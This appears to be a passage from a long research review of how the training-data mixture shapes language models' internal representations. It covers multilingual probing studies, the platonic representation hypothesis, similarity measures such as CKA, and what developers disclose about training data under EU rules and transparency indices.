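Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, measured the same vectors in three ways. They used the ordinary logit lens and the tuned lens, which first applies a learned correction to make each layer's vector resemble the last layer's. The third method, a Gaussian mixture model, does not use output words. At each layer, the researchers fitted one bell-shaped distribution to the vectors from each language's text and calculated which distribution a new vector most likely belonged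 to.

On questions in languages other than English, the ordinary lens gave English the most probability, while the other two favored the language of the question. In Llama 3.1, for example, the ordinary lens still gave English a high probability in layers where the clouds favored the question's language.

Both alternatives have biases. The tuned lens is trained to predict the last layer's output, so it may detect the output language too early. The clouds come from text in known languages, so they are good at detecting the input language. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that there is no known correct answer to compare the three methods with.

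Differences between models are more reliable than the absolute amount of English, because researchers can measure every model the same way. When Bayazit and colleagues used the same logit-lens method on translations between other languages, English was a strong competitor in Llama 2 7B, weaker in Aya-23-8B and weaker still in Apertus-8B, a more multilingual open model. Versions of a model with and without instruction training gave similar results, which suggests that the differences arise in pre-training. But the three models also have different designs and tokenizers, so, as in the six-model comparison, the data mixture may not be what explains the ordering.

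*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found a similar contrast in newer models. Alibaba's Qwen-3 switched to English at earlier layers than a Swallow model did. The paper presents its logit-lens evidence as suggestive and does not claim to have found a cause.

### Training with different language shares

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, varied the language shares directly. They trained five 12-layer models, each with about 178 million parameters, on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. All five used the same architecture and a tokenizer built from equal amounts of each language. Each model was trained on about 3.55 billion tokens, which gives the following mixtures.

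| English share | Share of each other language | Tokens of each other language |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5% | 89 million |
| 70% | 7.5% | 266 million |
| 50% | 12.5% | 444 million |
| 20% | 20% | 710 million |
| 0% | 25% | 888 million |

To examine the models, the researchers trained cross-layer transcoders. These resemble sparse autoencoders, but they use features to approximate what the model's MLPs calculate, not the vectors themselves. Let h(ℓ) be the input to the MLP in layer ℓ. The transcoder first computes a list of features, most of which are zero:

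z(ℓ) = ReLU(E(ℓ)h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))

It then approximates the MLP's output in layer k from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

m̂(k) = D(1→k)z(1) + D(2→k)z(2) + … + D(k→k)z(k) + c(k)

Training sets the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c. A feature from layer 2 can contribute directly to layer 9, so the transcoder does not need a new copy of it at every layer in between. This makes the model's calculations easier to trace.

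Harrasse and colleagues then measured how multilingual each feature is. They counted the text sequences in each language that activated the feature and divided by the total to get five shares, p₁ to p₅. The feature's score is the entropy of these shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

| Sequences that activate the feature | Score |
|---|---|
| All German | 0 |
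| Half French, half German | 0.43 |
| 60% English, 10% each of the others | 0.76 |
| 20% of each language | 1 |

In all four models trained with English, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6. The middle layers therefore used many of the same features for all the languages, whether English made up 90% of the data or none of it. The researchers call this shared space "a fundamental architectural property".

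That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Depth was the only design feature they varied, and they changed the training text along with it. Their four-layer models, trained on translated children's stories, did not have the rise and fall, but either the depth or the simpler text could be responsible.

Some features did change with the mixture. Harrasse and colleagues traced the features that help models complete "The opposite of 'men' is". For Arabic, a group of features related to men and women was missing in the model trained on 90% English but present in the models trained on 50% English or less. Adding the group's directions to the 90% model's vectors restored the correct answer. That model's training data included only 89 million Arabic tokens, so this may be another case of a representation that needs a minimum amount of text. The evidence comes from a single prompt,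 though, and the researchers grouped the features by hand.

The researchers also report that the overlap between English features and those of other languages rose from 77% to 84% as the English share grew from 20% to 90%. These figures are hard to reconcile with their printed definition, under which a feature belongs to a language only if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could then belong to two languages only if its sequences split exactly evenly between them, which should almost never happen. Either the researchers used a different definition or the overlap figures are wrong.

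### A shared space can still favor one language

The logit-lens comparisons suggest that the middle layers depend on the mixture, while the entropy curves suggest that they do not. The results differ mostly because the two methods measure different things. The entropy curve can show that languages share features, but not which language activates those features most. For example, a feature that is active 60% of the time in English and 10% in each other language has an entropy score of 0.76, and the score would be the same if Arabic and English traded places. The logit lens identifies the closest words, but it does not show whether the same features are active in other languages.

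Both findings can therefore be true. The mixture may determine which language's words lie closest to a shared set of concepts. Harrasse and colleagues have released their five models, so researchers could check this by applying the logit lens to each. Because the models share a tokenizer, this test would avoid the problem that complicates the comparison between Llama 2 and Swallow.

Model size probably explains less of the conflict. The models trained from scratch are about 70 times smaller than those that Zhong and colleagues compared, but Harrasse and colleagues also found the rise and fall in Llama 3.2 1B. Each mixture apparently had only one training run, so a change of a few points in overlap could be chance. Five separate runs are much less likely to produce the same curve by chance.

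How much languages share representations also appears to depend on their proportions in the training data. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) trained models on two copies of English that were identical except that they had no tokens in common. Models trained on equal amounts of each copy transferred little between them, but with unequal amounts, performance improved and the representations of the two copies became more closely aligned. The link between alignment and performance was less clear for English and French, so the effect may be weaker in real languages.

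Sharing across languages also takes time to develop. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2025) examined checkpoints of BLOOM, an open multilingual model. After 1,000 training steps, a probe could identify the language of a text about equally well from any layer of the 560-million-parameter version. By step 400,000, the probe's accuracy in the first layer had fallen to 57%, and the middle layers carried less information about language than the last ones. Over the same period, individual neurons came to respond to the same concept in several languages. When the researchers activated neurons they had linked to a concept using Spanish text, the model wrote about that concept in English.

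Riemenschneider and Frank attribute this to limited capacity, since one representation of "house" takes up less of it than a separate one for each language. If so, the amount of sharing should depend on model size and training length as well as on the mixture. Two models with the same language proportions could differ in how much their languages share representations because one trained for longer.

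### Adding a second language

None of these studies compares the effect of the mixture with the differences between random seeds. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) makes this comparison using 40 matched models of 310 million parameters, to test whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English words. Some models were trained only on English, and others on equal amounts of English and one of eight other languages.

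The researchers measured where 1,000 English concepts fall along 50 contrasts, such as "wedding dress" between "red" and "white". For each model, let u be the direction from "red" to "white", scaled to length 1, and x the vector for "wedding dress". The concept's position is the dot product x · u, and the disagreement between two models is the absolute difference between their positions. They calculated the average disagreement between an English-only and a bilingual model, then subtracted the average disagreement between English-only models with different seeds. A positive result means that the second language changed the positions more than a new seed did.

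| English steps, English-only / bilingual | Total steps, English-only / bilingual | English documents | Median excess disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 / 1,500 | 1,500 / 3,000 | Same | 0.16 |
| 1,500 / 1,500 | 1,500 / 3,000 | Different | 0.18 |
| 3,000 / 1,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 | Same | 0.53 |
| 3,000 / 1,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 | Different | 0.32 |

The excess was positive in every comparison and, on average, largest in the middle layers. This is good evidence that the training regime changed the representations by more than chance, but weaker evidence that the second language was responsible. The bilingual model trained for twice as long in the first two rows and saw half as much English in the last two, so no comparison rules out both training length and the amount of English as explanations. Comparing an English-only model after 1,500 steps with another after 3,000 would show how much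 of the difference comes from training length alone. Mukherjee and colleagues saved checkpoints every 500 steps, so this would require no new training.

Their examples of direction are more specific to language, because the same concept sometimes moved toward opposite ends of a contrast depending on the second language, even though all eight bilingual models had trained for equally long. But each bilingual condition had only one seed, so chance could have produced some of these reversals.

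The alignment step matters less than the paper implies. The researchers first used Procrustes alignment to match the two models on 3,000 common words. The result was 0.386 whichever layer's vectors they used for the fit, and they count this as a strength. The two figures had to be identical, though, because a rotation turns x and u together and so leaves x · u unchanged. A more flexible alignment, which can also stretch the space, gave 0.580 and is a more useful check.

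The measure also affects where the difference appears. The excess was much larger in the layers' vectors (0.386) than in the embeddings (0.014) when measured by position along the contrasts, but smaller in the layers' vectors (0.015) than in the embeddings (0.029) when measured by each concept's 25 nearest neighbors.

This experiment compared training text without a second language to training text with a 50% share of one. It supports the claim that training text affects representations, but it can't show that a 20% share has a different effect from a 50% share.

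### Languages with little training text

Comparing languages within a single model also controls for architecture. Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, compared 30 languages in nine Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. For each language, they calculated the average cosine similarity between the vectors of random pairs of tokens. A high average means the language's vectors point in similar directions, which makes its tokens harder to tell apart. Because the developers have not disclosed their mixtures, the researchers estimated each language's share from its size in MADLAD-400, a public collection of web text.

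Languages with less text had more similar vectors in the last layer of every model. The rank correlation between amount of text and similarity was −0.95 in Llama 3.1 8B, −0.58 in Qwen3 8B and −0.25 in Gemma 3 12B. Within one model, all languages share the same architecture, optimizer and seed, so none of these can explain the pattern by itself. The tokenizer could explain it, because it may split words in rarer languages into more pieces. Amharic, the only one of the 30 languages with its own script, did not fit the pattern.

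Differences between the model families are harder to attribute to data. In Gemma, the similarity was high in most layers and fell sharply in the last. Meyer and Buys suggest that this reflects Gemma's extra normalization steps, its larger vocabulary, or other training choices such as distillation. They do not claim that the amount of data is the main cause of a model's geometry.

To test the effect of more text, they also continued training each model on ten African languages, one at a time, with and without an added penalty for similar vectors.

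| Model | Change in last-layer similarity, more text | Change, more text and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.020 | −0.202 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.004 | −0.691 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.054 | −0.180 |

Adding more text alone made little difference, and in Gemma 3 12B the vectors became slightly more similar. Changing the training objective had a much larger effect. The amount of extra text was small by pre-training standards, about 152 million words for Hausa and 35 million for Sesotho, so more text, or the same text earlier in training, might have had a larger effect.

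## How similar models are when their training data differ

The number and language experiments show that changing the training text can change a model's representations. But models from different developers, trained on different corpora, often arrange the same inputs in much the same way. If models develop similar representations regardless of their training data, the data mixture can have only a minor effect.

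### The platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as neural networks improve, their representations converge on a "shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Text and images are like shadows cast by the same world.

To compare two models, the researchers give both the same n inputs. For each input i, they find the k inputs with the closest vectors in model A, called N_A(i), and do the same in model B. The similarity score is the average overlap:

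score = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

If k is 10 and the two models share three of an input's ten nearest neighbors, that input scores 0.3. The method can also compare a text model with an image model, as long as every image has a caption.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different designs, training objectives and datasets. Models that could solve more tasks had more similar representations than weaker models did. The researchers then compared language models with vision models on images and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model predicted text, the more its representations resembled those of the vision models. Text and photographs differ far more than any two text corpora do, so this result seriously challenges the idea that data drives differences between models.

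They argue that each additional task or training example rules out some representations, so a model that must handle many tasks or examples has fewer options. They add that a larger model is more likely to reach the best remaining option. On this theory, varied training data helps cause convergence, so a model trained on a narrow corpus should converge less.

In theory, two models trained on different corpora should arrange their representations the same way only where the corpora contain the same associations. British and Australian text, for example, associate "beach" with different months. This prediction follows from the mathematical argument in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), which concerns an idealized model whose dot products approach the pointwise mutual information of events, the measure of association that also explains the circle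 of months.

The same paper proves a version of the hypothesis for models that learn by matching pairs of related inputs. If two datasets depict the same world and pair the same states of it, the best solutions are identical up to a rotation. Ordinary language models, which predict the next token, don't meet these conditions. A text encoder with 109 million parameters trained by matching pairs aligned more closely with vision models than language models 660 times its size did.

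### Problems with the evidence for convergence

A common alternative to counting neighbors is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Researchers subtract the average vector from each model's vectors and make a table, K for one model and L for the other, of the dot products between every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

It equals 1 if the two arrangements match after a rotation, a reflection or a uniform change of scale.

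In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger models can score higher on such measures even if their representations have nothing in common. One reason is width, the number of values in each vector. For n unrelated pairs of vectors, each made of d independent random numbers, the expected CKA is about d/(n + d), or 0.8 with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 numbers per vector. The inflation is smaller for real vectors because they vary mostly along a few directions. For k neighbors, the neighbor score has a much lower baseline of k/(n − 1), which is about 1% for ten neighbors among 1,024 inputs and does not depend on width.

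The other reason is that deeper models have more chances of a high score by luck, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 32-layer models have 1,024.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by repeatedly shuffling one model's vectors, so that each is paired with the wrong input, and recalculating the score each time. They set a threshold τ that only a small share of the shuffled scores exceed, then rescale the real score s as (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25. After this correction, the trend toward convergence largely disappeared from CKA and similar measures of overall arrangement. It remained in the neighbor score, which means the models increasingly agree about which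 inputs are close together, but the exact distances between those inputs did not converge.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the original hypothesis is about a strong form of agreement, while shared neighbors are evidence only of a weak one. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the number of test items from 1,024 to a million and found a much weaker link between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models. A castle's nearest neighbors in a small set may be old buildings of any kind, but in a very large set they are mostly other castles, so the models have to agree on finer distinctions.

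*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) partly defends the hypothesis. The trend continues in newer language models if the captions are clean and informative. Even so, language and vision models agree much less with each other than models of the same kind do.

Some of the similarity between language models may come from their architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports an average CKA of 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for the same kinds of models with random parameters. Random networks have learned nothing from data, but they tend to give similar inputs similar vectors, so a high CKA score is poor evidence that two models learned the same thing.

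### Similarity across language model families

Hu and colleagues' study of concepts provides some of the best evidence of similarity among language models. It compares 23 base models from six families, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Most pairs scored above 0.7 on a version of CKA that removes the inflation caused by width. In the shuffling test, scrambling the words across sentences lowered the agreement.

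They also found that context affects words in similar ways across models. They measured how a word's vector moves when a neutral sentence is replaced with one about, for example, the word's sensory properties. To predict this movement for a new word in Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged the movements of other words in Llama, giving more weight to those that moved like the new word in Qwen2.5-7B. The predictions were clearly better than those made after shuffling the weights in the average. Words that respond alike to context in Qwen therefore also do so, to some extent, in Llama.

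Models with MMLU scores closer to that of Qwen2.5-32B, the strongest model in the study, also had patterns of movements more like its own (a correlation of 0.78). The correlation with model size was only 0.31 and could easily be due to chance. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of ability from that of training data quality. Five of the 16 models in this comparison belong to the Qwen2.5 family, so they probably share much of their training data with Qwen2.5-32B.

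Corpora from different developers also overlap. Many include Wikipedia, books, and text from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Because of this overlap, models would likely have similar representations whether training data determines those representations or hardly affects them. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need models whose corpora differ in known ways.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 versions of models from different points in training, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Some had trained on The Pile, a mix of web text, books, code and scientific papers, and others on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. All passed through the same phases. Early on, a model's probability for a word mostly reflected how common the word was. Later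 it depended more on the preceding words, first one and then several. The word's frequency, the frequency of the five-word sequence it completes, and its similarity in meaning to the context together explained 86% to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions at their peak, and at least half at nearly every other point.

This is good evidence that models with different corpora learn in a similar order, but it concerns predictions, not internal representations. The corpora also may not differ much for this purpose, since using word counts from the other corpus hardly changed the results. The correlation of at least 0.93 between the predictions of transformers and those of two other architectures from step 80 onward comes from models all trained on OpenWebText, so it shows that architecture made little difference to these predictions and is not evidence about the effect of data.

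### Experiments that vary the training data

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, varied how much training data two models share. For text, they trained pairs of small transformers on either simple children's stories or Shakespeare. They divided each corpus into 80 blocks and varied the share of blocks that both models received, from none to all. They kept the architecture and the amount of data fixed and repeated each condition with six seeds. The models' CKA similarity rose steadily with the overlap, both on text like the training data and on Wikipedia articles.

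These pairs differ in their documents but barely in their mixture, because two random halves of Shakespeare contain the same kind of text. The effect may also be larger than in a normal training run. The settings allow about 160 million tokens of training, while Shakespeare's complete works contain fewer than a million words, so the models could have seen each line more than a hundred times and memorized much of the text.

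A second experiment came closer to changing the mixture. The researchers trained each model on up to three corpora, from a list that included stories, code, textbooks and web text, and varied how many corpora two models had in common. Similarity again rose with the overlap. The experiment changed both which domains were present and how many documents the models shared, but it did not test different proportions of the same domains.

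The researchers use mutual information to measure how closely the similarity between models follows the overlap in their training. It was 0.360 for shared data, 0.566 for shared tasks, and 0.747 for both together. The figure for tasks comes only from image classifiers that learned to label shapes, digits and colors, while the other two average over several kinds of models, so the higher figure for tasks does not mean that tasks matter more than data in language models.

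Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025), in *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, used corpora that differed much more. They studied BERT, an older transformer trained to fill in missing words, whose published version was trained on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. They trained new models of the same design on seven specialized corpora, ranging from 56,000 words of short questions to 100 million words of online comments. They also trained the published model further on each corpus.

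They then fitted simple probes to the models' vectors, using 100 to 1,000 labeled examples. The table shows the average scores for four tasks when the specialized text came from the same source as the task. The sentiment scores are accuracies, and the toxicity scores are F1 scores.

| Task | Specialized text only | General text only | General, then specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of movie reviews | 84.1 | 81.4 | 87.1 |
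| Sentiment of tweets | 71.9 | 71.8 | 77.5 |
| Toxicity of Wikipedia discussions | 50.5 | 50.1 | 54.7 |
| Toxicity of online comments | 18.4 | 23.6 | 25.9 |

In the first row, 18 million words of movie reviews produced more useful vectors than 3.3 billion words of general text, but it took 80 passes over the reviews. After 40 passes, the score was only 61.7, so the length of training mattered at least as much as the choice of corpus.

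Additional training helped more when the specialized corpus resembled the task's text. The rank correlation between the improvement and the share of the task's word sequences that also appeared in the corpus was 0.74. With a different measure of resemblance, it was 0.57. The content of the corpus is therefore related to what a probe can read from the vectors, but the scores don't measure how similar the vectors are.

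In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) compared internal representations directly. They trained four models with 254 million parameters each on the same roughly 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Three of the models had first trained on 2.5 billion tokens of artificial data (logical derivations, bracket-matching patterns, or tasks such as sorting), about 2% of each model's total training.

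At the end of training, the model that started with logic had middle layers less similar to those of the model without artificial data than either of the other two models did. Its vectors also varied along fewer directions. Yet it was only slightly better at predicting web text, with a perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among) of 11.07 against 11.18. A small amount of unusual data at the start of training may therefore have a lasting effect on representations that barely shows in the loss. This is tentative because each model had only one full training run.

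### Comparing differences with chance

Suppose two models trained on different corpora have a CKA of 0.70. If two runs on the same corpus with different seeds typically score 0.95, something besides chance has made the models less alike. If such runs typically score 0.71, chance alone could explain almost all of the difference. Mukherjee and colleagues' bilingual study included a same-corpus baseline of this kind, but Hu and colleagues' comparisons across model families did not. Cheng and colleagues trained models from extra seeds for 10 billion tokens each and found that the pattern of similarity among a model's own layers was stable across seeds, but they did not report how similar one seed's vectors were to another's.

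The seed baseline depends on the similarity measure. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tested three measures on ten BERT models that differed only in random seed. The one based on canonical correlation, which looks for matching directions in two sets of vectors, exaggerates the effect of chance. By this measure, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own model.

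CKA has the opposite weakness. The researchers deleted directions from the last layer's vectors one at a time, starting with those along which the vectors varied least, until the change was larger than the typical difference between seeds. They also tested how well a probe could still predict a sentence's sentiment. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletion, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Measure | Directions deleted before the change exceeds the seed difference | Probe accuracy at that point |
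|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the loss of most of the sentiment information because it gives so much weight to the directions with the most variation. If vectors spread a tenth as far along one direction as along another, the first direction contributes only one ten-thousandth as much to the sums in the formula. The high CKA scores across model families therefore do not rule out large differences in the information carried by directions with less variation.

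### Unstable features

Sparse autoencoders can detect finer differences, but their results vary between runs too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model, with the same data in the same order, varying only the starting parameters. They matched each pair's features one to one and counted a feature as shared if both its input and output directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match.

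In Llama 3 8B, the autoencoders had about 131,000 features each and shared only 30% of them. In a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, they had about 33,000 each and shared 42%. When the researchers trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Longer training and an older type of autoencoder increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it.

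A feature found in only one of two language models may be present in the other but missing from its autoencoder. Researchers can reduce this risk by training several autoencoders per model.

Models may differ less in how their features are arranged overall than in which features they have. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired features from different models that were active on the same tokens. They found that the relations among the paired features were much more similar across models than random pairing would produce. But they kept only pairs that shared a keyword among the tokens that activated them most, which leaves out the features most likely to differ. Their main comparisons are also between models from the same developer, and two of the four model pairs (two Pythia models, and Llama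 3 and 3.1) have essentially the same training data.

### How models can converge and still differ

Two models can agree almost perfectly on overall similarity and still encode a particular property in different ways. In this example, each model gives a word two numbers:

| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| walk | (10, 1) | (10, 1) |
| walked | (10, −1) | (10, −1) |
| eat | (−10, 1) | (−10, −1) |
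| ate | (−10, −1) | (−10, 1) |

The first number identifies the verb. In model A, the second number is 1 for the present tense and −1 for the past. In model B, this is true only of "walk", and the signs are reversed for "eat".

The CKA of the two models is 160,000/160,016, or 0.9999. The neighbor score with k = 1 is 1, because each word's nearest neighbor in both models is the other form of the same verb. But a linear probe can classify the tense of all four words in model A and at most three in model B. Adding (0, −2) turns "walk" into "walked" in both models. It also turns "eat" into "ate" in model A, but moves "eat" further from "ate" in model B.

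The platonic hypothesis is mainly about the large-scale pattern, which these two models share. The data hypothesis can still be true of how they encode tense. Fu and colleagues' number embeddings are a real example, as they have matching Fourier peaks but very different probe scores.

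## What developers disclose about their training data

The amount of overlap in training text may explain why models from different developers resemble each other or differ, but nobody can check this without knowing what text each developer used. The European Union and California now require developers to publish some information about their training data, and most large developers do. But neither law requires them to publish the proportions in their data mixtures, and few do so voluntarily.

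### Four levels of disclosure

The European Open Source AI Index is a database that tracks how open released models are. In a guide for the index, *Assessing data transparency*, Blankvoort (2026) distinguishes four things a developer can publish about training data, each with a different main use.

| What the developer publishes | Main use, according to Blankvoort | What it adds to a study of representations |
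|---|---|---|
| List of sources | Checking whether rights were respected | Which domains are present |
| Exact mixture | Theoretical evaluation | How much weight each domain had |
| Filtering method | Replication | Which documents in each domain remained |
| Full dataset | Open-source development | Which words appear, how often and with what |

A developer can publish an exact mixture without explaining how it filtered the text, or the reverse. Any of the four levels is enough to satisfy the index, so a model listed as having open data may still have an unknown mixture. Some research needs the fourth level. For example, Merullo and colleagues needed the text itself to produce their word counts for OLMo.

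The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the training data summaries that EU law requires. It gives each summary one grade for transparency, meaning how clear and complete it is, and another for usefulness. The table below combines the grades that the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed on 2 December 2026 with what developers have published elsewhere.

| Model | Published information about training text | Grades for EU summary |
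|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 (November 2025) | Full dataset, mixture and filtering code | Not listed |
| Apertus (September 2025) | Sources, mixture, filtering code and scripts for rebuilding the data | A, A+ |
| SmolLM3 (July 2025) | Sources, and exact mixture for each training stage | B+, B+ |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | General types of source | C+, C |
| Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | General types of source | C, C |
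| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | General types of source | D+, D+ |
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Main subjects, and a total in the "trillions" of tokens | No summary found |
| Qwen3 (April 2025) | General types of source, and a total of 36 trillion tokens | Not listed |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Four broad domains, and a total of 15.5 trillion tokens | Not listed |

The first three are fully open models. The other six are open-weight models, whose developers disclose only part of the first level and describe filtering only in general terms, if at all. For example, Moonshot names Kimi K2's domains as web text, code, mathematics and knowledge, but doesn't give the share of each. The lab's list doesn't include newer Qwen or Kimi models, even among those the lab thinks should have a summary.

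DeepSeek's technical reports describe the architecture of its models in detail, but the training mixture remains unknown. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) reviewed V3 and R1 and found that the company had not disclosed its dataset. Earlier DeepSeek papers describe how the company removed duplicates and selected text, but too abstractly for anyone to reproduce the process.

Developers can also disclose less about a new model than about its predecessor. Meta published the shares of code, mathematics and multilingual text in Llama 3's training data, but Stanford HAI says Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

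### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score large AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of transparency. In the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

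Companies that release their models' weights are not necessarily open about other things. On the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open-weight models are much more widely used, averaged 30.

The fall in the average is partly due to changes in the index. Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators and added new companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, but the company was one of six whose information the researchers had to collect themselves. Still, some companies did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

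A company could score 98 out of 100 without publishing its data mixture, because only two of the 20 indicators on data concern composition, one by domain and one by language. To meet the indicator for public datasets, a company must list the five largest sources by volume, which reveals their order but not their shares.

### Two models with 17% code

Percentages alone would not be enough to compare two models' training data. Two developers could each train a model on 10 trillion tokens and report 17% code, the share that Meta gave for Llama 3, but the code in the two datasets could be very different.

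| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Code in the first 8 trillion tokens | 17% | 10% |
| Code in the last 2 trillion tokens | 17% | 45% |
| Code written by people | 1.7 trillion tokens, one pass | 0.2 trillion tokens, six passes |
| Code written by another model | None | 0.5 trillion tokens, one pass |
| Distinct code tokens | 1.7 trillion | 0.7 trillion |
| Python, as a share of code processed | 20% | 70% |

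Model B sees less than half as much distinct code as model A. It probably learns less from its fifth and sixth passes over the same files than from the first four, and the extra passes may lead it to memorize particular programs.

Model B also gets more than half of its code in the last fifth of training. Developers of real models change the mixture during training in similar ways. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on 12% code for the first 8 trillion tokens, 15% for the next 2 trillion and 24% for the last 1.1 trillion. The average is about 14%, but a model trained on 14% code throughout could end up with different representations. The same problem arose with Swallow, because nearly all its Japanese text came last.

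Filtering can change a category's contents without changing its name. Model A's developer might keep nearly every file in public code repositories, while model B's might keep only files that a classifier rates as good teaching material. Such files probably contain more comments in plain English. Words like "sort" and "list" would then appear next to code more often in model B's training data, which could change how the model arranges their vectors. Both developers would still call the category "code". The same applies to web text, where one developer might keep half of the pages in an archive and another only a tenth.

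The half a trillion tokens of synthetic code also reflect the training data of the model that wrote them. If that model was trained mostly on Python programs written in one style, model B's training data will contain more of that style than its developer's list of sources suggests. Distillation, as with Gemma 2, has a similar effect.

Developers also define categories differently. Suppose model A's developer counts only program files as code, and 3% of the remaining 8.3 trillion tokens, or about 0.25 trillion, are programming tutorials and forum answers. A developer who counted those pages as code would report 19.5% code for the same corpus.

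Even with identical files and categories, each category's percentage of tokens depends on the tokenizer. If a corpus has 4 terabytes of prose and 1 terabyte of code, a tokenizer that averages 4 bytes per token on both makes code 20% of the tokens. Another tokenizer might also average 4 on prose but only 2.5 on code, perhaps because it splits indentation into many pieces, and code would then be about 29%.

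| | Prose tokens | Code tokens | Reported share of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tokenizer | 1 trillion | 0.25 trillion | 20% |
| Second tokenizer | 1 trillion | 0.4 trillion | 29% |

A more informative disclosure would give, for each domain and training stage, the number of tokens processed, the number of distinct tokens, and any models that generated part of the text. Researchers would still need the documents, or enough detail to reconstruct them, to see much of how filtering changed the data.

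### The EU's public summaries

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), the duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office began enforcing it on 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before the duty took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

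Developers must use a template that the European Commission published in July 2025 and describes as a "common minimal baseline" (*Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, 2025). The template has three sections. The first covers the developer, the model and the overall amount of data. The second covers public datasets, private datasets, text collected by web crawlers, user data and synthetic data. The third covers how the developer respected copyright holders' wishes and removed illegal content.

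The template does not require developers to disclose proportions. They report the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The largest amount in the middle range is ten thousand times the smallest. Falcon-7B's 1.5 trillion tokens and Gemma 2 9B's 8 trillion would both fall into the middle range, and Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 would fall into the top one.

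Developers published many more summaries as enforcement approached. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By 2 December, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80, including at least one from each of those six companies. It had graded 64 of them, and most summaries from large developers received a C or D.

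The lab also listed 46 models that it thinks legally require a summary but for which it could not find one. They include OpenAI's gpt-oss and IBM's Granite 4.1 and 4.2, even though IBM scored high on the transparency index. Some of these summaries may exist. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab complains that developers often publish summaries on obscure pages, and says it found some only by accident.

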